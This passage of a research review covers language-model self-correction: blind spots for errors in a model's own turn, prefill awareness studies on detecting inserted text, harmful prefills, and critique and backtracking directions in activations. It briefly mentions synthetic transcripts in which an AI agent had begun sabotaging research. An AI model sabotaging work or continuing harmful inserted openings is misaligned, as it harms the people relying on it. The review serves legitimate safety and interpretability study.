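To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain mistakes and corrections. The traces came from a 10% sample of Mixture-of-Thoughts, a public collection, limited to those under 1,024 tokens. The limit removed most of the mathematical traces, which tend to be long, so over 98% of those left were on other subjects.

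| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before → after | Right answers, error in user's turn (%) | Right answers, error in model's turn (%) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 0.889 → 0.212 |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. External accuracy also fell on two of the datasets, but the large increases in the middle column show that most of the improvement is real. For comparison, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama, trained on about 600,000 traces, had blind spots 84.1% smaller than those of the corresponding Llama models.

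Tsui interprets this as a general habit of correcting errors that the model learned in one field and applied in another. The result supports that view, with reservations. The other subjects in Mixture-of-Thoughts are coding and science, and chemistry and physics problems can contain plenty of arithmetic, so data that is "non-mathematical by source" may still include math. A comparison run suggested that the error-correcting content accounts for a large share of the improvement. But the solutions left in that run still ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is a form of trial and correction. Training on essays or legal analysis that contain corrections would be a stricter test.

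Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so a model that had learned to doubt whatever it had just written would score well. The evaluation needs items with correct reasoning too, just as a test of refusal needs harmless requests.

Tsui planted only harmless mathematical and logical errors, so these results don't establish whether the training would help a model recover from a harmful opening. The two cases are similar in that Gemma-2 could also recognise long harmful prefills when asked about them but almost never refused while continuing them. This similarity might reflect a shared mechanism, but it would also arise if models had separate mechanisms for refusing and correcting that each worked better from a new turn. It would take little work to test whether the training helps by giving harmful prefills to both the fine-tuned Llama and a version trained on the same traces without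 the corrections.

### Errors that models make themselves

The 64.5% figure describes planted errors, and Tsui doesn't offer it as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. For a more natural test, Tsui took uncaught mistakes that three small Qwen and Llama models had made in existing datasets. Each model was then shown its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and dataset. Without the hardest competition problems, the rates on one dataset were between 10.5% and 12.5%.

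Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Even so, roughly nine in ten natural errors remained uncorrected after the attribution was changed, while Llama corrected 65% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they came from a user. An experimenter can plant a mistake in a step the model finds easy, but a model's own mistakes cluster where its knowledge is weak, so changing their attribution helps little.

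Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied natural errors on problems that each model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Four models stated their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their confidence still averaged between 95% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more for 8.7% of Llama's errors and at most 1.6% of the other models' errors.

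Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. This raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points compared with a stated confidence of 95%. Like "Wait", a sign of doubt inside the model's own turn can start a correction without any change of role. But the same low number after a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. This is the mathematical counterpart of overrefusal, and it shows why making a model more doubtful in general is a poor substitute for finding the error.

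### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an error as a small disturbance $\delta_0$ in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows as the model writes. If $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, the disturbance after $T$ steps is

$$\delta_T = F_T\,\delta_0, \qquad F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

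The spectral radius $\rho$ of the matrix $F_T$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If $\rho$ is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero; otherwise, at least one disturbance persists. By the central theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, provided that the change at each step is bounded, each state equals the previous one plus a differentiable update, and the largest eigenvalue isn't repeated.

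The part about disturbances growing or shrinking is standard mathematics, but its link to the blind spot is much less secure. Tsui inserted both the user's error and the model's own error as text, yet the proof represents the user's error as text in the prompt and the model's as a disturbance in the model's internal state, so it assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It also assumes that a model can revise an error whose disturbance dies away, but the model could just as well lose track of the error and keep the wrong answer. Finally, the "previous state plus an update" form describes how a transformer gets from one layer to the next, while $F_T$ applies it from one token to the next.

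A second theorem concerns "Wait". Petrova and Vejsiu define a word's sensitivity $\kappa$ as the relative size of the change it makes to the internal state, and they state that it triggers correction when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate $\kappa$ at about 0.243 for "Wait" and compare this with a threshold of 0.026, the value at $\rho = 0.95$. But their first theorem predicts no blind spot at $\rho = 0.95$, so "Wait" would have nothing to repair. Where the blind spot exists, the threshold is zero or negative and every word passes it. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous there. The derivation has another problem, because its algebra requires $\kappa$ to be *less* than the threshold to keep $\rho$ below 1, and the text then reverses the inequality.

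Petrova and Vejsiu estimate $\rho$ at 1.31 for a Llama model and 1.22 for a Qwen model, both with blind spots above 60%. For two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%, they estimate it at 0.81 and 0.74. They report that predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the predicted percentages come from a line fitted to the data. Because the models fall into two distinct groups, many other differences between ordinary and reasoning models would fit about as well.

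They also argue that reinforcement learning can remove the blind spot and that fine-tuning on error-free examples can't. But one of their two "reinforcement learning" models is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained by fine-tuning on R1's outputs. That model and Tsui's 5,306 traces suggest that fine-tuning is enough to remove the blind spot when the examples contain mistakes and their corrections.

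## Whether a model notices that the words are not its own

In Tsui's experiments, the chat template labeled each turn with its speaker. A model might also infer that someone else wrote words in its own turn, and its recovery might depend on that inference.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to notice that words attributed to it are not its own. Their study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, measures detection and resistance separately. A model detects an insertion if, when asked, it correctly reports that someone tampered with its earlier text. It resists if it returns to the view it would otherwise have expressed, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

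### Insertions on harmless preferences

A harmful prefill is a poor test of detection, because a model that breaks off may be refusing the harmful content rather than noticing that the words are not its own. Wang and colleagues instead used everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each model about 1,500 of these questions in seven wordings and kept the ones it always answered the same way. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test: three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini Flash models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

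The inserted text argued for one of the two options. It was an unfinished chain of thought, roughly the first 25 words of the reply, or a complete earlier reply followed by the user's request for a final answer. In the main tests, the model being tested had written this text itself in a separate session, where it was instructed to argue for that option. The text therefore matched the model's way of writing even though it came from outside the conversation.

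After each reply, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own. They scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{inserted}) + P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{untouched})\big].$$

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the inserted reasoning that argued against its preference. It never flagged untouched text, so its balanced accuracy was about 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of such insertions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. The models gave these verdicts immediately. When Opus could reason first, its balanced accuracy rose to 96%.

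Models often detected an insertion without resisting it, or resisted one they had not detected. The two middle columns of the following table show the rates that Wang and colleagues report, and the outer two are calculated from those and the overall detection rates.

| Claude Opus 4.5, text inserted against its preference (%) | Flagged it and returned to own view | Flagged it but followed it | Didn't flag it but returned to own view | Didn't flag it and followed it |
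|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 24 | 11 | 25 | 40 |
| At the start of the reply | 7 | 28 | 12 | 53 |
| As an earlier reply | 5 | 4 | 28 | 63 |

Opus was more likely to return to its own view when it flagged inserted reasoning (69% of cases) than when it didn't (38%). When the text was inserted at the start of its reply, the two rates were nearly the same (20% and 18%).

Even the larger difference doesn't show that detection caused resistance, because the model was asked about tampering after it had replied. A model that had just contradicted the inserted text could infer from the contradiction that someone had tampered with the text. About half of Opus's explanations for flagging an inserted earlier reply cited a contradiction of this kind.

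Style and content also affected detection and resistance differently. When another model rephrased the inserted text but kept its argument, Opus's odds of detecting it rose 4.7-fold and Sonnet's rose 5.7-fold, while resistance changed little. Making the text argue against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied Opus's odds of resisting by 32, but its odds of detecting by only 1.7.

This looks close to a double dissociation, but the figure of 32 partly results from the design, because a model can resist an argument for its own preference only by abandoning that preference. Comparing only arguments against the model's preference is more informative. Among these, resistance rose steeply with how consistently Opus had given its original answer, while detection stayed flat.

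### What gives an insertion away

A model that says it didn't write a piece of text may be reacting to a superficial feature. For inserted reasoning, 97% of Opus's explanations cited an odd structure, usually the visible thinking block that contained the text. The published example of an unaltered reply also has such a block, so the explanations may not give the real reasons for Opus's judgments.

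Results from longer transcripts were inconsistent. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software repairs from those of other models fairly well, but was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it had written a successful repair that was actually by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported remembering "the whole thinking process". In some transcripts, the evaluation software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed its verdicts on chats.

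Models also rarely mention an insertion unless asked. Wang and colleagues took 198 public conversations, replaced one of the assistant's messages in each, and had 14 models continue them. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers, including Africa and Souly, likewise describes models' ability to notice inserted text as shallow and rarely spontaneous.

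Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when asked how likely it was that a message had a different source. Given one replaced and one original message, it rated the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But the original messages came from public datasets, so Opus had written neither version. This test shows that a model can notice a change of author within a conversation, which is different from recognising its own writing.

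### How models read their own text

A model may also process its own text differently without reporting that it recognises it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in how certain models are about the next token. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

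Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. In further tests, the difference in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy used here) for models with about 70 billion.

The effect comes from training after the base-model stage. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show it. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Preference training then extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting.

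Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. A token's surprise, $S = -\log p$, is high when the model considered that token improbable. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

Since $H$ is the model's expected surprise, the fraction on the right measures how far a token's surprise departs from it. More surprising tokens led to higher entropy. In chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the model along its internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, which suggests that the representation has a causal role.

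Asvin G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but the surprise mechanism doesn't require any representation of the self. A model's own text is predictable to it, and any equally predictable text should lower the model's entropy in the same way.

They also had Llama-3.1-70B answer questions and then state whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. The test used eight pairs of questions, each with an open question, such as "Think of a food", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". When a short opening about haggis followed the open question, the model usually reported a prefill.

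For every token it reads, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. After the model had finished its answer, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values for the open question with those for the specific one, leaving the answer and its keys and values unchanged. Before the swap, the model gave a "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics where it had reliably detected short prefills. After the swap, the probability was below 0.01 in four of those topics and 0.16 in the fifth.

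The swap also produced false reports. When the model had freely chosen a food and the experimenters then swapped in the numbers for "Describe haggis", the model reported a prefill that had never happened. The swap had this effect in all eight topics, although in some the effect depended on when they made the swap.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention while reading the question and compares its answer with that intention when asked for a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they were given. But the swap replaces the model's record of the question along with any intention. A description of pizza doesn't fit the request "Describe haggis", so the model may only be checking whether the answer suits the question. A better control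 would swap in the numbers from another open question about food, worded so that the model plans to choose a different dish.

The explicit verdict doesn't seem to use the surprise signal. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part within the model's representations of surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Applying only the inside part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the outside part reproduced the whole effect. Llama therefore seems to have at least two separate ways of responding to text it would not have written. The experiments didn't test whether either helps the model refuse after a harmful opening or correct a planted mistake.

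### A single word in the model's own turn

A very short insertion may offer nothing to detect. The word "No" has almost no style, and any model could have written it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted one-word answers into the turns of 22 open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. A user asks, for example, whether chess is a sport, Armstrong inserts Yes or No as the model's answer, and the user then asks whether chess is physically demanding. If $\ell$ is the log-odds that the model answers Yes to the second question, the effect of the inserted word is

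$$\kappa = \ell(\text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{first answer No}).$$

A positive $\kappa$ means that the first answer pulls the second towards it. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, $\kappa$ was often not positive, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was positive for only 19% of pairs. Some negative values are reasonable, because a model that has called a tomato a fruit should be less likely to call it a vegetable. But the tendency to stick to an earlier answer can also change with the system prompt, even in a single model. In one Qwen3 model, the share of positive pairs was 12% when the system prompt described a person answering a survey and 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

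Armstrong traced the effect to one direction in each model, called the self-commitment direction. Armstrong calculated it by subtracting the activations at an inserted "No" from those at an inserted "Yes" and averaging over questions. Removing this direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In the chat models, removing a random direction left at least 75% of the effect.

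Removing the self-commitment direction can also damage a model. In Gemma-2-27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15.4. When the first token was left untouched, perplexity rose by only 10% in that model and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 chat models. Even then, two small Qwen3 models reversed their answers to 34% and 40% of questions asked in isolation. In those two models, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the influence of an earlier answer.

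The name "self-commitment" also implies that the effect depends on the answer being in the model's own turn. Armstrong didn't test this, since all the inserted answers were in the model's turn. If the same Yes or No in a user's turn had the same effect, the direction would represent the word, not the model's commitment to it.

The self-commitment direction also differs from Tsui's conversational-role direction, which represents whose turn contains the text. Armstrong changed the word but not the turn, so the self-commitment direction represents which answer the text gives.

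There seems to be no published comparison of the self-commitment and conversational-role directions, although both researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An experimenter could measure the angle between the directions in each model, then remove the self-commitment direction after a planted error and count the corrections. For the reverse test, the experimenter could steer along the conversational-role direction after an inserted Yes or No and check whether $\kappa$ shrinks. If each intervention affected only its own task, the influence of an earlier answer and the failure to correct an earlier mistake would probably have different causes.

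### Whether recovery depends on recognition

A model could recover by judging that the inserted content is bad, without noticing that it didn't write it. Whether "24 × 7 = 158" is wrong or an instruction is dangerous doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Wang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a model can return to its own view without flagging the inserted text. They repeated their test with 331 weightier questions, such as whether the model would endorse a statement about seeking power or whether an action is morally acceptable. Opus resisted inserted reasoning that opposed its view 86.8% of the time, up from 48.7% on everyday questions, while its balanced accuracy in detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Assuming Opus still never flagged untouched text, it flagged only about 5% of these insertions, so it must have returned to its own view without flagging anything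 in more than 80% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also examined the 493 replies in which Opus resisted on these questions. Almost none disowned the inserted text. When Opus objected openly, it criticised the question or described the inserted answer as its own mistake, such as "overthinking". A model can therefore recover in this way without reporting an insertion. Opus could still have responded to something unfamiliar in the text without reporting it, since the verdict records only what a model says when asked.

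The retraction experiments provide a stronger argument, because the unsafe text was often the model's own. Sel and colleagues trained models to withdraw violations they had written, and *Self-ReSET* restarted models from their own unsafe reasoning. Those models learned to recover even though nobody else had written the text. After Peng and colleagues trained models on unsafe reasoning, self-reflection appeared throughout the models' reasoning, which suggests a general habit of checking.

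Recognizing inserted text may still help a model resist it. A system prompt warning Opus that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. But the prompt also told Opus not to let such text steer it, so some of the increase may come from following that instruction. With the warning, Opus also wrongly moved away from 12% of untouched earlier replies, up from 1%.

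Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the insertions harder to recognise by having them imitate the model's ordinary replies. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and from 35% to zero for inserted reply openings. Resistance also fell, but by less. Detection may have contributed to resistance, or the imitations may have been more persuasive.

A model can also appear to recognise inserted text when it is reacting to bad content. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun a serious violation, such as sabotaging research. GPT-5.2 declined to continue in about 94% of them. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier actions in 88%. The study did not include transcripts of Opus's own misconduct for comparison, so Opus might have disowned those too.

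None of these tests used standard harmful openings or planted arithmetic errors. An experimenter could write each harmful opening and each wrong sum in two styles, the tested model's and another model's, while keeping the content the same. In some runs, the experimenter would measure how often the model refused or corrected the error. In separate runs, the experimenter would ask the model about tampering before it continued, so that its recovery couldn't influence its answer. If style changed how often the model detected tampering but not how often it refused or corrected the error, detection would play little part in either kind of recovery. If style changed refusals but not corrections, or the reverse, that would be evidence that the two kinds of recovery work differently.

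## An arithmetic slip planted in the reasoning: spoken and silent correction

A reasoning model can correct a planted mistake while it is still reasoning, or it can leave the reasoning wrong and give the right answer in its reply. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues found that some models nearly always leave the reasoning wrong. One of their examples is a school word problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The experimenters started a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning with a few lines ending in "3 + 4 = 6". The model used this sum and concluded that Janet sells 10 eggs for 20 dollars. In its reply, it worked through the problem again using 3 + 4 = 7 and got the correct answer, 9 eggs for 18 dollars, without mentioning the earlier 20 dollars.

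### How often the correction is silent

Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write a faulty opening for each question in GSM8K and MATH500. They told it to make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step, stop there and give no hint that anything was wrong. They tested Qwen3-4B and three of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models (the Llama-based R1-8B and the Qwen-based R1-14B and R1-32B). A small checking model compared both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final reply with the correct answer.

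| Slips corrected (%) | In the reasoning, GSM8K | Only in the reply, GSM8K | Only in the reply, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | under 6 | 55.1 | 41.0 |
| R1-14B | under 6 | 77.4 | 58.2 |
| R1-32B | under 6 | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7 | 20.1 | 10.8 |

Qwen3-4B behaves quite differently from the R1 models. On MATH500 it corrected 81.9% of the slips in its reasoning, which left few for the reply. (The paper's appendix gives 5.8% instead of 10.8% for the last cell.)

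Phan and colleagues present silent correction as a new finding, but Yee and colleagues described something similar in 2024. When a number in a GSM8K solution was off by 1, GPT-4 recovered 79% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 68%. Yee and colleagues classed most of GPT-4's recoveries as "faithful", meaning roughly that the text supports the correction. For Claude, faithful recoveries made up only 3% of all responses. So two models can recover at similar rates but differ greatly in how much of the recovery they write down.

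In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI used yet another criterion, looking for text that recognises a mistake and addresses it.

| Study | Counted as spoken | Counted as silent |
|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | The model points out the error, redoes the calculation or states the right value straight after it | The right answer appears without text that supports it |
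| Essential AI | The text recognises and addresses the mistake | The answer is right without such text |
| Phan and colleagues | The reasoning ends on the right answer | The reasoning ends on a wrong answer and the reply gives the right one |

The reply that gives Janet 18 dollars would count as a silent correction for Phan and colleagues and for Essential AI. Yee and colleagues would probably count it as faithful, since it shows the new calculation. Because the studies classify the same reply differently, their percentages can't be compared directly.

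Essential AI's results suggest that the two kinds of correction develop separately. It planted errors in reasoning about mathematics, code, logic and trivia, added the word "Wait", and tested 40 checkpoints saved during the training of the OLMo-2 base models. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved with a spoken correction rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute (a correlation of 0.86), while the share solved silently showed no trend (0.01). So models start to correct mistakes aloud well before anyone trains them to hold conversations or to reason at length. The silent category is loose, though, because it includes every right answer in which the classifier found no acknowledgement of the error, and the classifier missed 24% to 39% of the acknowledgements that people had marked.

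### Noticing the mistake or doing the sum again

GSM8K is public, so the R1 models may have memorised some of its answers. To check, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, settings and numbers. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about 30 oranges from Carlos's orchard. On the rewritten problems, the R1 models still gave right replies after wrong reasoning in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20% to 49%, so memorised answers can't explain these results.

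It is harder to rule out that the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues conclude that it doesn't ignore its reasoning, because R1-32B still recovered 66.8% of the time when the question was hidden, compared with 74.0% when it was visible. But in their published example, the reasoning still includes the facts that Janet collects 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 and charges 2 dollars. A model can redo the sum from those facts without noticing that the old total was wrong.

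Another variant made the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". On MATH500, this lowered R1-14B's recovery rate from 58.2% to 32.6% and R1-32B's from 53.8% to 32.2%, although the paper says that it lowered recovery slightly. On harder problems, many of the silent corrections therefore seem to happen only when the reply doesn't rely on the reasoning.

More reasoning can even lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 80.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly when Phan and colleagues closed its reasoning right after the slip, but about 63%, counting both spoken and silent corrections, when it could continue reasoning. It probably did worse because it built on the slip. Yee and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, which recovered from 79% of GSM8K errors when the wrong number appeared once and from 26% when it appeared twice.

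A model could correct a slip in this way without having detected it. The consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found only compare numbers as they appear in the text, so few mismatches remain for them to detect once a model has carried "6" through the rest of the problem. But if the model writes "3 + 4 =" again in its reply, it recomputes the total and gets 7. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that models spotted errors much better when activations from higher layers were copied into lower ones, perhaps because the right result is normally computed too late for the check to use it. They tested one-step sums, so applying their findings to Janet's eggs is an extrapolation.

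If recalculation explains silent correction, then silent correction should fail when the step is too hard to redo in passing. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) report failures of this kind in *Process or Result?*. They gave models a problem together with reasoning that was correct except for the final result, where they had changed one to six digits. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 redid an eight-digit by seven-digit multiplication and wrote correct steps, but then gave the tampered product as its answer. This is the reverse of the Janet's eggs example, since the working was correct and the answer was wrong. The study is very small, with only six word problems, and the reasoning was in the user's message instead of the model's own turn. I expect the size of the numbers to matter a good deal, but nobody seems to have varied it alone.

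### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues believe that the models do detect the slip, and they looked for a direction in the activations that represents this. For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they paired two runs that both ended in the right reply. One run had correct reasoning, and the other had a planted slip and a wrong conclusion. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, subtracted one average from the other, and averaged the differences over the $N$ questions:

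$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\big(\bar{h}_{\text{slip}}(q) - \bar{h}_{\text{clean}}(q)\big)$$

To see what this critique vector might mean, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The top-scoring words for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For R1-32B, they included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually".

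They then added the vector to one layer, or subtracted it, while the model looked for mistakes in solutions it hadn't written. The solutions came from ProcessBench, which contains mathematics, and BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains arithmetic and logic tasks. In both, the model has to identify the wrong step or say that there isn't one.

| Accuracy with the vector subtracted / absent / added (%) | ProcessBench | BIG-Bench Mistake |
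|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 / 78.7 / 81.2 | 50.5 / 54.3 / 57.9 |
| R1-8B | 39.0 / 40.5 / 43.0 | 20.5 / 25.6 / 32.9 |
| R1-14B | 70.5 / 72.1 / 73.8 | 51.7 / 53.4 / 54.7 |
| R1-32B | 73.0 / 75.7 / 77.9 | 52.1 / 54.9 / 57.3 |

The effects are mostly small, but they are in the same direction in every row. Steering with the model's input embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. A random vector with the same norm as the critique vector would have been a stronger control, since the embedding's norm may be too small to have much effect.

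The vector had a larger effect on recovery itself. With a slip planted in its reasoning on GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and just above 50% with it subtracted. These runs sampled tokens at random, so the 77% may differ from the earlier figures.

Phan and colleagues also report gains on ordinary benchmarks without planted errors, but I find those gains hard to accept as they stand. Qwen3-4B's unsteered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K is 57.7% in one table, while another table implies 96.0%. On the AIME competitions, the gains are one or two problems out of 30.

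### Detection, or only a corrupted trace?

In each pair, the run with the correction also has a wrong sum in its context, and the other run does not. The critique vector could therefore represent only the wrong sum. To test this, Phan and colleagues applied a classifier trained on the same pairs to runs where the model kept the slip and answered wrongly. The classifier labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with about 99% of real recoveries.

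They argue that the classifier must be picking up the correction because it labels close to 50% of failures as recoveries, the rate expected from guessing. But 50% is the wrong comparison. A classifier that responded only to successful correction should label almost none of the failures as recoveries, and one that responded only to the corrupted reasoning should label nearly all of them. The observed rate is between the two, somewhat closer to the second. With the question hidden, it fell to 34% in R1-32B and 46% in R1-14B but stayed at about two thirds in the smaller models. The classifier, and presumably the vector, seem to mix successful correction with corrupted reasoning.

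A new classifier, trained only on runs with a planted slip, ranked a successful GSM8K run above a failed one 89% to 99% of the time. However, it used activations from the reply, where a successful run already contains the right numbers and a failed one contains wrong numbers, so it could have learned that difference. Kwon's refusing vector had the same weakness, because it came from tokens where the model was already refusing. Reading the activations at the marker that closes the reasoning would show whether anything like detection happens before the reply begins.

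Steering shows that the vector affects error correction, but it doesn't establish that the vector is the model's ability to criticise itself either. Adding a vector that meant only "there is a mistake in the text above" would also make a model search harder for mistakes. It would make the model find mistakes in correct work too, and Qwen3-4B did sometimes reject correct solutions with the vector added.

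### Errors that nobody planted

Silent correction nearly disappears when the mistakes are the models' own. Without any planted text, R1-8B gave a right reply after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of all GSM8K questions, the highest rate for any model on either dataset. Most of those questions offered nothing to correct, though, because the reasoning was right. The reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of questions, made up of the 1.9% with a right reply and 15.6% with a wrong one. The recovery rate is therefore

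$$P(\text{right reply} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}) = \frac{1.9}{1.9 + 15.6} \approx 0.11.$$

That 11% is the right comparison for R1-8B's rate of at least 55% after planted slips. The gap is still large, but the factor is about five rather than thirty. The same calculation gives 5% to 9% for the other three models on GSM8K, with each figure based on a handful of questions.

Two features of the comparison exaggerate the gap. These figures include as correct any reasoning in which the model slips but fixes the mistake before the reasoning ends, so they leave out spoken correction of natural errors. The natural failures also come mainly from questions that are hard for the model, whereas GPT-5 planted slips in both easy and hard questions. A fairer test would collect the occasional failed attempts at questions the model usually solves.

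Other searches for silent correction of naturally occurring errors have found little. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model makes an error and later fixes it without comment, and found none except on questions the model had probably seen in training. The natural sample that Yee and colleagues examined also supports the use of planted errors less than it first appears to. Of 74 faulty GPT-4 solutions, only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the working, and 6 more skipped steps in a way that resembled silent recovery.

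A model's activations may still contain information about errors that the model doesn't fix. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its finished reasoning was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a right one about 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

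Some of this must come from the probe detecting how difficult a problem is. When Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the average error score was 0.28 for right attempts and 0.48 for wrong ones, a real but much weaker separation. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the model, the scores were 0.45 and 0.50.

None of their attempts to use the signal helped much. Removing the probe's direction while the model reasoned raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and asking it to revise only the wrong answers raised it by one. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. I doubt that detection was the main obstacle, because revising only the wrong answers barely helped even though the experimenters had identified them perfectly. Yet the models could solve many of the problems.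 Qwen2.5-3B solved 60% of them at the first attempt, and 73% in at least one of three fresh attempts. Revising may work worse than starting over because the old solution is still in the context, which would fit the idea of a pull towards existing text.

Yuan and colleagues' results don't directly contradict the work on the critique vector. Their probe direction separates right from wrong reasoning, while the critique vector comes from runs in which the model had already reached the right answer. It is also easier to help a model redo 3 + 4 than to help it with a step it doesn't know how to do.

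### Doubt and backtracking

Spoken correction often starts with a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, traced part of this habit to a representation the model had before it learned to reason at length. They took 300 reasoning traces from R1-8B and marked where it backtracked, meaning it dropped one line of thought and tried another. They fed the same traces to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1-8B, and averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted its average activations over the traces in general to get a backtracking direction.

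Adding this direction to R1-8B made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction is also close to the one computed from R1-8B's own activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ward and colleagues infer that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had. Arditi and colleagues similarly found that the refusal direction already responds to harmful prompts in base models, though this doesn't show that the two directions are related.

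Unlike the critique vector, the backtracking direction doesn't translate into words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that comes before them. It is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Ward and colleagues regard it as one part of the mechanism. They measured how often the model wrote such words, not whether it fixed any errors, and they studied only one reasoning model.

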